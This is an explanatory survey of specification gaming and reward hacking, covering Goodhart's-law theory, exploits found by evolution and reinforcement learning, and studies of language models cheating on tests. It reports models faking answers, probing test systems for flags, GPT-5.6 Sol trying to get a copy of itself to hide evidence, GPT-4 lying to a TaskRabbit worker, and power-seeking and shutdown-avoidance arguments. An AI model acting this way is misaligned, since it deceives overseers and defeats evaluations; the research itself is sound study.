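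Suppose that one candidate in 1,000, regardless of its true value, triggers a bug that adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points, and everything else stays as before. A search that tries 10 candidates has a 99 percent chance of avoiding the bug, and the winner's expected true value is still about 1.1. With 100 candidates, that expected value rises to about 1.6. With 1,000 candidates, the chance of avoiding the bug is only 37 percent. If any candidate triggers it, the winner is almost certainly the one with the largest bonus, whose true value is no better than average. The winner's expected true value therefore falls to about 0.8. With 10,000 candidates it is close to zero, even though the population contains candidates with true values above 3.

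The designer would see the score rise throughout. The true value would also rise for the first hundred candidates, so early success would be poor evidence that the proxy was safe. Researchers have measured similar curves in trained systems, with the true value rising and then falling.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Pushing the measure further becomes useless under what they call a weak Goodhart's law and harmful under a strong one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which deals with language models trained on human feedback, proves that in the limit of optimisation the true value returns to zero in many cases, but in others it grows without bound despite some error in the measure.

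Large errors matter less if the true values also have a heavy tail. If a few candidates are far better than the rest, they can outscore those whose scores are inflated by error. Maier, Maier and David (2025) call this the benign case in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They take the term from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which extends the analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal.

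That extension matters because error and true value are often related in real systems. In the example above, the bug was as likely to help a good candidate as a bad one, so the winner's expected true value could not fall below average. With Feldt's controllers, the error was largest and the true value lowest when the braking force was enormous. A search that maximised the score would then choose a candidate much worse than a random one.

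Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimisation, because the error can grow along every dimension that the proxy leaves unconstrained. But they acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and that a developer can't know the tail of the error in advance. This also means that nobody can confirm in advance that the tail is heavy. Their conclusion is a reasonable ground for caution, but the mathematics doesn't establish it.

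### Extremal, causal and adversarial failures

In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal well over the ordinary range but not beyond it. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this can happen because the designer fitted too simple a model. A straight line may describe the data well until the search moves to values where the curve bends. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Feldt's simulator similarly failed above the largest force its memory could hold. Cheney's simulator was presumably accurate enough for the soft robots its designers had in mind, but not for the tiny ones the search produced.

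*Embedded Agency* describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. A designer can estimate ordinary noise by measuring a few candidates several times. But repeated measurements would have revealed the overflow in Feldt's simulator only if one of the candidates had braked hard enough to cause it.

In the causal variant, someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a chatbot example in which longer answers tend to be better, but only because informative answers tend to be long. A scoring model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting for its score will then produce longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also include direct manipulation of the measure, such as a teacher changing pupils' grades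 without improving their education. The GenProg candidate that deleted the file of correct answers did much the same thing.

The adversarial variant requires another agent with goals of its own. In Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example, which they treat as possibly apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a looser definition, which counts a trained system as adversarial if it actively manipulates the proxy. The file-deleting program, which arose through random edits and was kept because of its fitness score, might meet that definition, but it had no goals that conflicted with its designers' goals.

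The categories overlap, and not everyone finds them useful. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, since more selection always helped in the normal example. For someone running an evolutionary search, whether the true value will keep rising matters more than which category applies.

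### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues looked for proxies that would be safe however the search behaved. They call a proxy unhackable on a given set of policies if it never gives the worse of any two a higher score. Such a proxy may still give equal scores to policies that the designer values differently.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. Scoring higher on this proxy means cleaning at least one more rewarded room, which always makes up for the loss of the kitchen.

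The guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy has the higher proxy reward, 0.6 against 0.5, but the lower true reward, 0.6 against 1.5. With random policies, the difference in proxy reward can be arbitrarily small, while the kitchen still adds a full point of true reward.

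Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the set contains every policy, including randomized ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if at least one of the two gives every policy the same value. In the first case, the proxy is as good as the true reward. The second case is useless in practice, because either the proxy can't guide the search or the designer doesn't care about the result.

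The theorem still applies if the designer considers only policies that score within some fixed margin of the best proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, so neither restriction helps. A finite set of policies always has some unhackable proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't exactly reproduce the true ranking, as in the cleaning example. But finding such a proxy requires knowing how the true reward ranks the policies, which the designer couldn't write down.

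The theorem is about which policies exist, not which ones training will reach. The two policies that make a proxy hackable might differ by a trivial amount. The definition also counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which is usually no threat. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Its proxy would give it no credit for this, but the outcome is very unlikely. They describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their definition arguably too strict.

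*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that is closer to what a designer would worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it, $\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}$, earns less true reward than the reference policy:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

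Under this definition, small disagreements no longer count, because the result has to be worse than what the designer already had. But the definition concerns the policy that scores highest on the proxy, and a real search may stop far short of it.

### Could the intended solution be easier to find?

An exploit does no damage if the search never reaches it. Real searches start from particular candidates, change them in small steps, and stop when they run out of time or computing power. If the intended solution is closer to the starting point than any exploit, a flawed proxy may still work well.

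High-scoring solutions do sometimes match what the designer meant. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in only five. In Bird and Layzell's experiment, half of the runs produced a genuine oscillator even though nearby computers were transmitting during the search.

If the exploit scores higher, finding the intended solution first protects the designer only temporarily, because a later candidate that finds the exploit will displace the intended solution unless the search stops before then. If the two score about the same, whichever appears first will tend to stay.

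Although the limits of search can prevent an exploit, they can also leave a search stuck on one when the intended solution scores higher. Suppose Sims had limited his creatures to a height of 2 metres. In the pole example, falling would then score at most 0.7 metres per second, and a creature that walked at 1 metre per second would beat it. But a population of fallers could evolve into walkers only through shufflers and stumblers, which score less than falling does. More generally, Lehman notes that even with a correct objective, a search can settle on a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, which may not be what the designer wanted.

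Hilda Osei built a small test of this kind for *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. A sensor rewards it for every square that doesn't look dirty. The robot can vacuum up the dirt and carry it to the bin one patch at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. Osei first wrote one policy by hand for each method and ran both on 20 random layouts. They scored nearly the same on the sensor, 23.9 for vacuuming and 24.0 for covering, though the vacuuming policy delivered an average of 3.6 patches to the bin and the covering policy delivered none.

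Both methods earned nearly the same sensor score, so which one the robot learned depended heavily on how easy each was to discover. Once the robot is standing on dirt, covering it takes one action, which a robot acting at random will soon try. Removing the dirt requires picking it up, finding the bin and depositing it there. After 500 practice episodes, the trained robot covered dirt and delivered none to the bin.

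Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for failing to deliver it, and mixed recorded examples of actual cleaning into the training data. The robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four patches. In an earlier version, new experience had gradually overwritten the recorded examples, and the robot's true performance had fallen back towards its original level. This suggests that the penalty wasn't enough and that the robot also needed help finding the intended solution. The evidence is thin, because Osei trained the robots on a single layout and the earlier version was not a planned comparison.

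In many tasks, exploits may be easier to find than the intended solution, because the requirements a designer leaves out are often the ones that make the task hard. For example, an empty list is easier to produce than a sorted one, and falling is easier than walking. People also tend to use automated search on problems they can't solve directly, so the intended solution is likely to be hard to find.

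This isn't true of every exploit. Some bring no benefit until several changes are all in place, and a search that proceeds by small improvements will rarely find those. The designer can also bias the search towards the intended solution by starting from a decent solution, supplying demonstrations as Osei did, or using a language model given a description of the task. The objection is strongest when every step towards the intended solution raises the score, no such series of improvements leads to the exploit, and the search is short.

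A longer search weakens this protection. If one candidate in a million contains an exploit, a search that tries 1,000 independent candidates has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, while a search that tries a million has a 63 percent chance. A better search method can have a similar effect. Skalse and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zhang and colleagues on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that researchers had used as a standard test for years. With better optimisation, the runner learned to cartwheel and moved so much faster than before that it broke the simulator.

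## Do neural networks trained by gradient descent fail in the same way?

Neural networks trained by gradient descent also find exploits, and some closely resemble those that evolution found. Gradient descent can find exploits that require thousands of tiny coordinated changes, which random mutation would almost never make together, but it tends to miss exploits that require a sudden jump. Large language models differ from both kinds of search because they can read a description of what the designer wants and still use an exploit.

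### Which exploits each method can reach

Evolution doesn't require a fitness function that changes smoothly, so one lucky mutation can carry a candidate past a range of bad designs to an exploit on the other side. Feldt's aircraft-braking simulator had such an exploit, because harder braking scored worse until the force overflowed. A search that followed the slope from gentle braking would presumably have moved away from the exploit, while evolution needed only one candidate that happened to brake extremely hard.

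Gradient descent has a different strength: it can change every adjustable number slightly at once, each in the direction that helps. Suppose a network adds up the 65,536 pixels of a 256-by-256 image, counting half of them as negative. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the helpful direction raises the total by about 655, whereas changing each by 0.01 in a random direction typically shifts the total by only 2.56 (0.01 times the square root of 65,536), because most of the changes cancel out. Gradient descent can therefore easily find an exploit made of a faint pattern spread over a whole image, which evolution would have to build up over many generations.

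Reinforcement learning usually relies on gradient descent too, but it can't compute a slope through the environment, which may be a video game or a physical robot. It treats the environment as a black box and learns only from the rewards that follow the agent's actions. Suppose an agent uses an exploit with probability $p$ and otherwise does what the designer intended. The exploit earns $R_e$ and the intended behaviour earns $R_i$. If a single weight $w$ sets the probability through the standard S-shaped curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, the slope of the average reward $J$ is

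$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = p\,(1-p)\,(R_e - R_i).$$

The slope depends on how often the agent already uses the exploit. If the exploit earns 10 points and the intended behaviour earns 5, the slope is 1.25 when $p$ is one half and only 0.005 when $p$ is one in a thousand. The algorithm also estimates this slope from the episodes it has run. When $p$ is one in a thousand, there is a 90 percent chance that 100 episodes will not include the exploit. But once the agent has found the exploit by chance a few times, it uses it more often, which makes the slope steeper.

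Reinforcement learning can therefore exploit any flaw in an environment, including a bug with no smooth path leading to it, as long as the agent's exploration sometimes triggers it. For example, agents that played hide-and-seek found several bugs in their physics simulator.

Sometimes exploration exposes a flaw in the reward almost immediately. Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and encouraged it to explore by rewarding it for reaching new screens. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent soon left the first room, then stayed in one part of the starting town. The animated water, flowers and characters there kept producing new screens, so the agent earned reward faster by watching them than by travelling to the next town. Whidden solved the problem by raising how much a screen had to differ from earlier ones to count as new.

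### A gait that both methods found

Cully's evolutionary search produced a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. Batra and colleagues got a similar result with a simulated humanoid, using an algorithm that combines reinforcement learning with a search for novelty. Simulated walkers normally restart when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. The team removed this rule and searched for gaits with every possible proportion of foot contact. They expected zero contact to be impossible. But the humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and almost never touching the ground with its feet.

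Dharna and colleagues cite the resemblance to support their view that creativity, and even mischief, are the rule for AI agents. The two results aren't independent, though, because both teams asked for gaits with as little as zero foot contact and set up the simulation so that falling over did not end the trial. Still, the comparison suggests that quite different search methods can produce similar exploits when given similar tasks.

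### Early cases from reinforcement learning and image translation

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit each one as it came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. According to the researchers' account, which Dharna and colleagues quote, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race.

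Someone who read only the reward function could easily have missed this. Awarding points for targets along a course is a sensible way to encourage progress if each target appears once, but not if the targets reappear and the boat can turn around. Circling was probably also easier to discover than racing, because a boat that steers at random will hit a few targets long before it completes the course.

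Human judgement can be a flawed objective too. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with a reward inferred from the choices of people who watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. One task was to grasp an object with a robotic claw, and the evaluators saw it from a single camera angle. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Training made the positions that people approved of more common, so the agent could learn this without any concept of a camera or an observer. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

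*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) combined gradient descent with evolution in an experiment on the video game Doom. Gradient descent trained neural networks to predict what would happen next in the game, and these networks then served as a simulator. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES trained a small controller entirely inside the simulator. The player had to dodge fireballs that monsters shot from across a room, and the score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to a limit of 2,100 (about a minute).

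In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, an evolved controller exploited a flaw in a game simulator, which was a neural network trained by gradient descent. In some runs, the controller moved in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. This doesn't work in the real game. The simulator was reliable only in situations similar to its training data, and the controller had learned to steer it into others. The controller also received the simulator's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

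CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style to another and back, had a similar problem without any reinforcement learning or evolution. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and another, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Two more networks check whether the results look like real maps and photographs. The loss also includes

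$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x\rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y\rVert,$$

which is zero if every image survives the round trip unchanged. The hope was that $F$ would have to express the content of the photograph in the visible features of the map.

A map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs correspond to the same map, and a perfect round trip should be impossible. But the trained networks reproduced such details. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although that area of the map looked plain grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, they saw a faint, fine-grained pattern in the grey. $F$ had learned to encode details of the photograph in the map, and $G$ had learned to recover them.

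They confirmed this by adding noise to the map. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied more smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, so most of the information was in the fine pattern, not the visible map.

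Chu and colleagues then produced such patterns deliberately. They started from an arbitrary map and used gradient descent to find small changes that would make $G$ generate a photograph of their choice. This worked with virtually any map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. Reducing the round-trip loss is a very similar calculation, so they consider it nearly certain that ordinary training finds the hidden patterns in the same way. The changes needed also became smaller as $G$ was trained for longer, which suggests that it was learning to respond to fainter signals. As in the earlier pixel example, the exploit makes a tiny change to each of thousands of pixels.

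### Does human data prevent exploits?

The agents that raced boats, grasped objects and played Doom had never been shown how a person would do the task. In 2022, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried to supply this knowledge for the video game Minecraft by training a network to imitate people in a large collection of online videos. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to obtain particular items.

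The reward function counted an item as obtained when it appeared in the player's inventory. Dharna and colleagues explain that a player can make an item appear there without crafting it, by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The resulting "ghost" item can't be used for anything. The network that had learned from the full range of videos collected the reward for a crafting table this way, but it made no further progress because it needed a real one to make a wooden pickaxe.

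Another version of the network, trained only on the first few minutes of human games, did not use the exploit. People spend those minutes gathering wood and making crafting tables and simple tools. The researchers hypothesize that this training made the network much more likely to craft properly from the start.

This fits the formula for the slope, in which an agent learns most from the behaviour it already uses often. Ghost-crafting earns a quick reward but a lower total, because it blocks the later rewards for better items. An agent that often crafts properly will reach those later rewards and learn that the glitch is a poor choice, while an agent that rarely does will mostly experience the quick reward. Human data seems to have helped by making the intended behaviour common when the exploit was available. A larger and more varied collection of human play did not have this effect. But the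 comparison involves only two versions of one system, so it's weak evidence for a general rule.

It also helped that the exploit was the worse strategy in the long run. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling scored higher than finishing the race. A boat that had first learned from human races would have started out racing properly, but further training would still have favoured circling if it ever discovered the lagoon. Human knowledge can even help an agent find an exploit that earlier agents missed, as happened in the dungeon game NetHack.

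### Exploits learned in training and exploits devised during a task

A language model can learn an exploit during training if reinforcement learning repeatedly rewards it. It can also devise one after training, when its weights no longer change. It may find a flaw in an unfamiliar task and exploit it within a single attempt, using the instructions, the files it can read and what it has learned about how tests work.

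A team led by Paul Christiano at OpenAI accidentally produced a clear example of the first kind by training a GPT model too far on a reward for positive sentiment. According to Dharna and colleagues, the model learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. At least once, it ended a story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Weddings scored highly, so training made them more common, just as it had made the boat circle. This didn't require the model to represent what the researchers wanted.

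When a model devises an exploit during a task, the designer's intent is often written in the instructions or obvious from them. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings to measure how often models use such exploits, five of which did not involve coding. In one, a sales assistant could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In two others, a programming problem came with a test that expected a wrong answer, and the model could decline to submit a solution. In another, the model was asked to answer a series of tasks stored in separate files, one of which was empty. According to the prompt, a program would check only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that the file was empty, read the checking program and made up a summary of an article that did not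 exist.

All the frontier models tested used exploits at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest rate, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. In a few of these settings, the behavior is arguably defensible. A model that passes a faulty test may be doing what the user appears to want, since the user supplied the test. Inventing a summary of a missing article is harder to defend.

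Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found evidence that training affects how often models use exploits in new tasks. They compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the model used exploits more often after this training, with relative increases from 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

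Developers often use coding problems for this kind of training, so the models may have learned the habit there. Anthropic has said that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code to fit particular tests, at least partly because its training had rewarded this. But some of the increase may be due to greater ability, because the models without this training sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to use the exploit.

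If models mainly worked out exploits by careful reasoning, they should use fewer when they can't reason first. The evidence is mixed. Every model used exploits more often with high reasoning effort than with low, though the margins of error overlapped in three of six cases. But the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. At least some exploits devised during a task may therefore come more from habit than from planning.

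### What happens when the designer states the intent

A language model can respond to a request, whereas a request has no effect on an evolutionary algorithm unless it is part of the fitness function. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles, in which the solver must recover a hidden piece of text called a flag. The models could cheat by looking up a published solution on the web or by searching the test system's own files for the flag.

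| Instruction about cheating | Attempts that involved cheating | Puzzles solved honestly | Puzzles passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 132 | 78 |
| Solve the puzzle legitimately | 18.6% | 174 | 30 |
| List of banned actions, with automatic failure | 8.5% | 174 | 11 |

The first row probably overstates how often models knowingly went against the designer's wishes, because no instruction in that condition forbade a web search. The last row is better evidence, since the instruction named the banned actions and eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

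Some models evidently cheated on puzzles they could solve. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, 11 of them by cheating. When told to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20, none by cheating.

It can be hard to establish whether a model understands that it is cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues separately labelled transcripts in which a model mentioned the rule against cheating and then broke it. But they also cite a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that, when asked, models acknowledged less than half the time that their cheating was impermissible. In the other cases, the models may not have understood the rule, or may not have admitted that they did.

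### Cheating and the measurement of ability

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. The research organisation METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

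METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate versions containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these runs:

| How cheating runs count | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
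|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to complete the task honestly, as Claude Opus 4.8 evidently could with some of the puzzles. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly more capable than the best other models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied.

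The rate of cheating also varies by type of task. In 2025 the organisation reported reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on general tasks and over 30 percent on research engineering tasks. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect the rate, so a figure from one set of tests may not apply to another.

GPT-5.6 Sol also concealed some of its misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. The GenProg candidate that deleted the stored answers did not conceal the deletion. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to detect and report. METR would be more concerned if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

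## What do these cases show about AI systems that overreach in pursuit of a goal?

GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond exploiting a flaw in a score when it tried to get a copy of itself to hide evidence. Some researchers fear that more capable systems will take resources, break into other computers or disable controls to reach their goals. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, partly from evolved circuits and simulated robots. They write that if a system can achieve its goal by reaching outside its sandbox, "it will do so". The evolutionary cases support part of the argument for this conclusion, but the rest depends on abilities that an evolved circuit lacks.

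### Overreach, reward hacking and instrumental convergence

Instrumental overreach means pursuing an assigned goal by means that go beyond what the designer would permit, such as taking resources or removing limits. It isn't an established technical term, but "reward hacking" doesn't cover the same ground. A system that hacks its reward gets a high score without producing what the score was supposed to measure. A system that overreaches may produce exactly that, and the designer objects to how it did so. The office-cleaning robot could do either or both:

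| What the robot does | Is the office clean? | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the dirt under a rug | No | Reward hacking |
| Disables the timer that ends its shift, and keeps cleaning | Yes | Overreach |
| Breaks into the control room and rewires the dirt sensor | No | Both |

A nuclear fusion project provides a mild case of overreach in which the score was not false. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a reactor. According to Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher whom Dharna and colleagues quote, the network kept the plasma stable, as intended, but used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists who ran the reactor asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained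 it.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, quotes his claim that unless people build them otherwise, "AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). His list of convergent means includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.

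Convergence concerns an agent's reasons and overreach concerns its behaviour, so either can occur without the other. The fusion controller overreached for a reason specific to its task, since few other goals would call for those coils. An agent with good reason to acquire more computing power might still stay within its allotted amount because its training made it respect such limits.

Bostrom introduced the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine that satisfies the literal criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. This is reward hacking by an extremely capable system. He uses "infrastructure profusion" for a machine that turns everything within reach into equipment for some harmless-sounding goal, such as settling a mathematical conjecture. That is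 closer to overreach, because the machine might really settle the conjecture. Sims's falling towers and GenProg's empty lists are small perverse instantiations. Evolutionary cases that resemble infrastructure profusion are much harder to find.

### How far the evolutionary cases support the argument

The argument that capable systems will overreach has three premises:

- A strong search finds means that its designers did not imagine.
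- In a rich environment, such means include taking resources, gaining access and removing limits.
- An objective that does not forbid these means permits them.

The evolutionary cases are excellent evidence that search can reach a goal in ways its designers didn't imagine. One clear case is enough to show this, so it doesn't matter much that the collections leave out runs where nothing odd happened.

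The cases also support the claim that an objective permits whatever it does not forbid. GenProg had no rule against deleting the file of correct answers, and deleting it earned a perfect score. But systems don't always exploit what an objective permits. Half of Bird and Layzell's runs produced a real oscillator, although nothing ruled out a radio. Dharna and colleagues' "will do so" is therefore too strong, because their anecdotes show only that systems sometimes do so.

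The evidence about resources, access and limits is much thinner. A few cases involve something like them, such as the evolved radio that used a signal from outside the experiment and the five-in-a-row program that won by crashing its opponents. A closer example comes from reinforcement learning. In the hide-and-seek experiment of Baker and colleagues (2020), one team of simulated agents hid from another among movable blocks, walls and ramps. The agents received reward only for hiding or finding. In an early version, the playground had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the space, the seekers learned to climb over barriers with ramps. The hiders then learned to force a ramp through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at a certain angle.

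Nobody rewarded the hiders for taking away their opponents' ramps, but doing so helped them win. Still, they took the ramps because ramps mattered in that game. Instrumental convergence concerns means that are useful for a wide range of goals, but none of these systems stockpiled resources for later use or gained access that would have helped it in other tasks.

The closest evolutionary case to the removal of a limit is an experiment by Wilke and colleagues (2001) on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. To block any mutation that made an organism replicate faster, the researchers tested every mutant in an isolated environment and discarded those that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to respond to the test environment's inputs by not replicating there, and then replicated quickly once they were back in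 the main population.

The organisms could have evolved to pass the test without the "understanding of the test" that Dharna and colleagues say showed in their behaviour. If a mutation happened to stop an organism replicating on the test inputs, the organism passed the filter, and any other mutation that sped up its replication elsewhere could then survive too. Over many generations, this would look like a strategy for evading the researchers even if no organism had any representation of them.

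### What must be added to an evolved circuit

The evolved radio likewise had no model of the laboratory, the oscilloscope or Layzell, and it did not choose radio waves over some other source of oscillation. The whole search found the loophole over many generations, and the resulting circuit could not find another one.

An AI system that overreached in the way Omohundro and Bostrom describe would need at least three things that the circuit lacked. One is planning, which lets a system evaluate a course of action before taking it. Suppose an exploit requires five particular actions in a row, with 20 actions to choose from at each step, and scores nothing until the last. A random sequence has a one in 3.2 million (20⁵) chance of being correct, and selection can't help because partial sequences score no better than useless ones. A system that knows what each action does can work out the sequence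 without trying any others. A system that plans can therefore find means that evolution rarely would, including many that involve obtaining something now to use later.

To overreach, a system also needs to be able to take many kinds of action. Layzell's circuits could only connect transistors, and the fusion controller could only adjust coils. GenProg's programs could delete files because they ran on an ordinary computer with permission to do so. Many language-model agents can run code, search the web and send messages, so they have far more opportunities to take resources or gain access.

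Finally, the system needs a goal that lasts long enough for such means to be useful. Suppose an agent produces one unit of work a day and can spend a day obtaining a second computer that doubles its output. If it did so, it would produce nothing on a one-day task, but 18 units instead of 10 on a ten-day task. The second computer increases total output if the task lasts more than two days. An agent whose goal expires when the user closes the window has little reason to accumulate resources, although it might still exceed its permissions during that session.

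These abilities come in degrees. Boudry and Friederich describe the goal of a chess program as "conditional, myopic, circumscribed, and non-reflective". The program plans many moves ahead, but only on the board, and it has no concept of what it is or how people trained it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra calls this kind of knowledge situational awareness. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that have it, because such systems will be more useful.

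A well-known test of GPT-4 shows how easy it is to overestimate a system's planning. Before the model's release, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether it could copy itself to other computers without help. When a website required visitors to solve a puzzle to prove they were human, the model had a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model came up with the lie that it had a vision impairment. Dharna and colleagues explain that the researchers had suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and carried out the model's actions on the web, although early press reports described the model as hiring a person on its own initiative.

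### When is it optimal to seek power?

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, contains the best-known formal result on instrumental convergence. They measure an agent's power in a situation by the average reward it could obtain from there across many possible reward functions. An agent has more power in this sense when it can still reach more outcomes. They prove that in certain environments, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions.

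A small example shows why. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and move to any one of four other final states. Each of the five final states has a different reward, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. If the five rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the off state has the highest reward in one fifth of the arrangements. In the other four fifths, the best policy is to stay on. With $k$ alternatives to the off state, the share is

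$$\frac{k}{k+1},$$

which rises to 99 percent when there are 99 alternatives. The agent doesn't need to value survival. Staying on is optimal simply because the best outcome is usually among those that it can't reach once it is off.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent always knows which one it is in and follows an optimal policy, so it makes no mistakes. The environment must also have a kind of symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. For results about final outcomes like those in the example, the agent must care enough about the distant future. "Most" means most of the possible ways to distribute rewards among the states, not most of the reward functions that people would actually write. A designer who gives the off state the highest reward has chosen from the remaining fifth, and the agent will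 let itself be switched off.

The theorem therefore shows that accepting shutdown is a special case among possible goals, so a designer who wants an agent to accept it has to design for it. It doesn't establish that training produces agents that resist shutdown, because trained systems are not optimal and designers don't choose rewards at random.

Maier and colleagues accept a version of the wider argument, writing that because control mechanisms prevent some high-scoring courses of action, continued optimisation will favour systems that resist control. They make this conditional on instrumental convergence and acknowledge that some critics dispute whether it is inevitable. But they begin the paper by arguing that training almost never produces a model that fully optimises its objective, because data, computing power and network capacity are limited. If so, a theorem about optimal policies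 can't be applied directly to trained models. Optimisation might still push models towards resisting control, but that would have to be shown for the training methods people use.

### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

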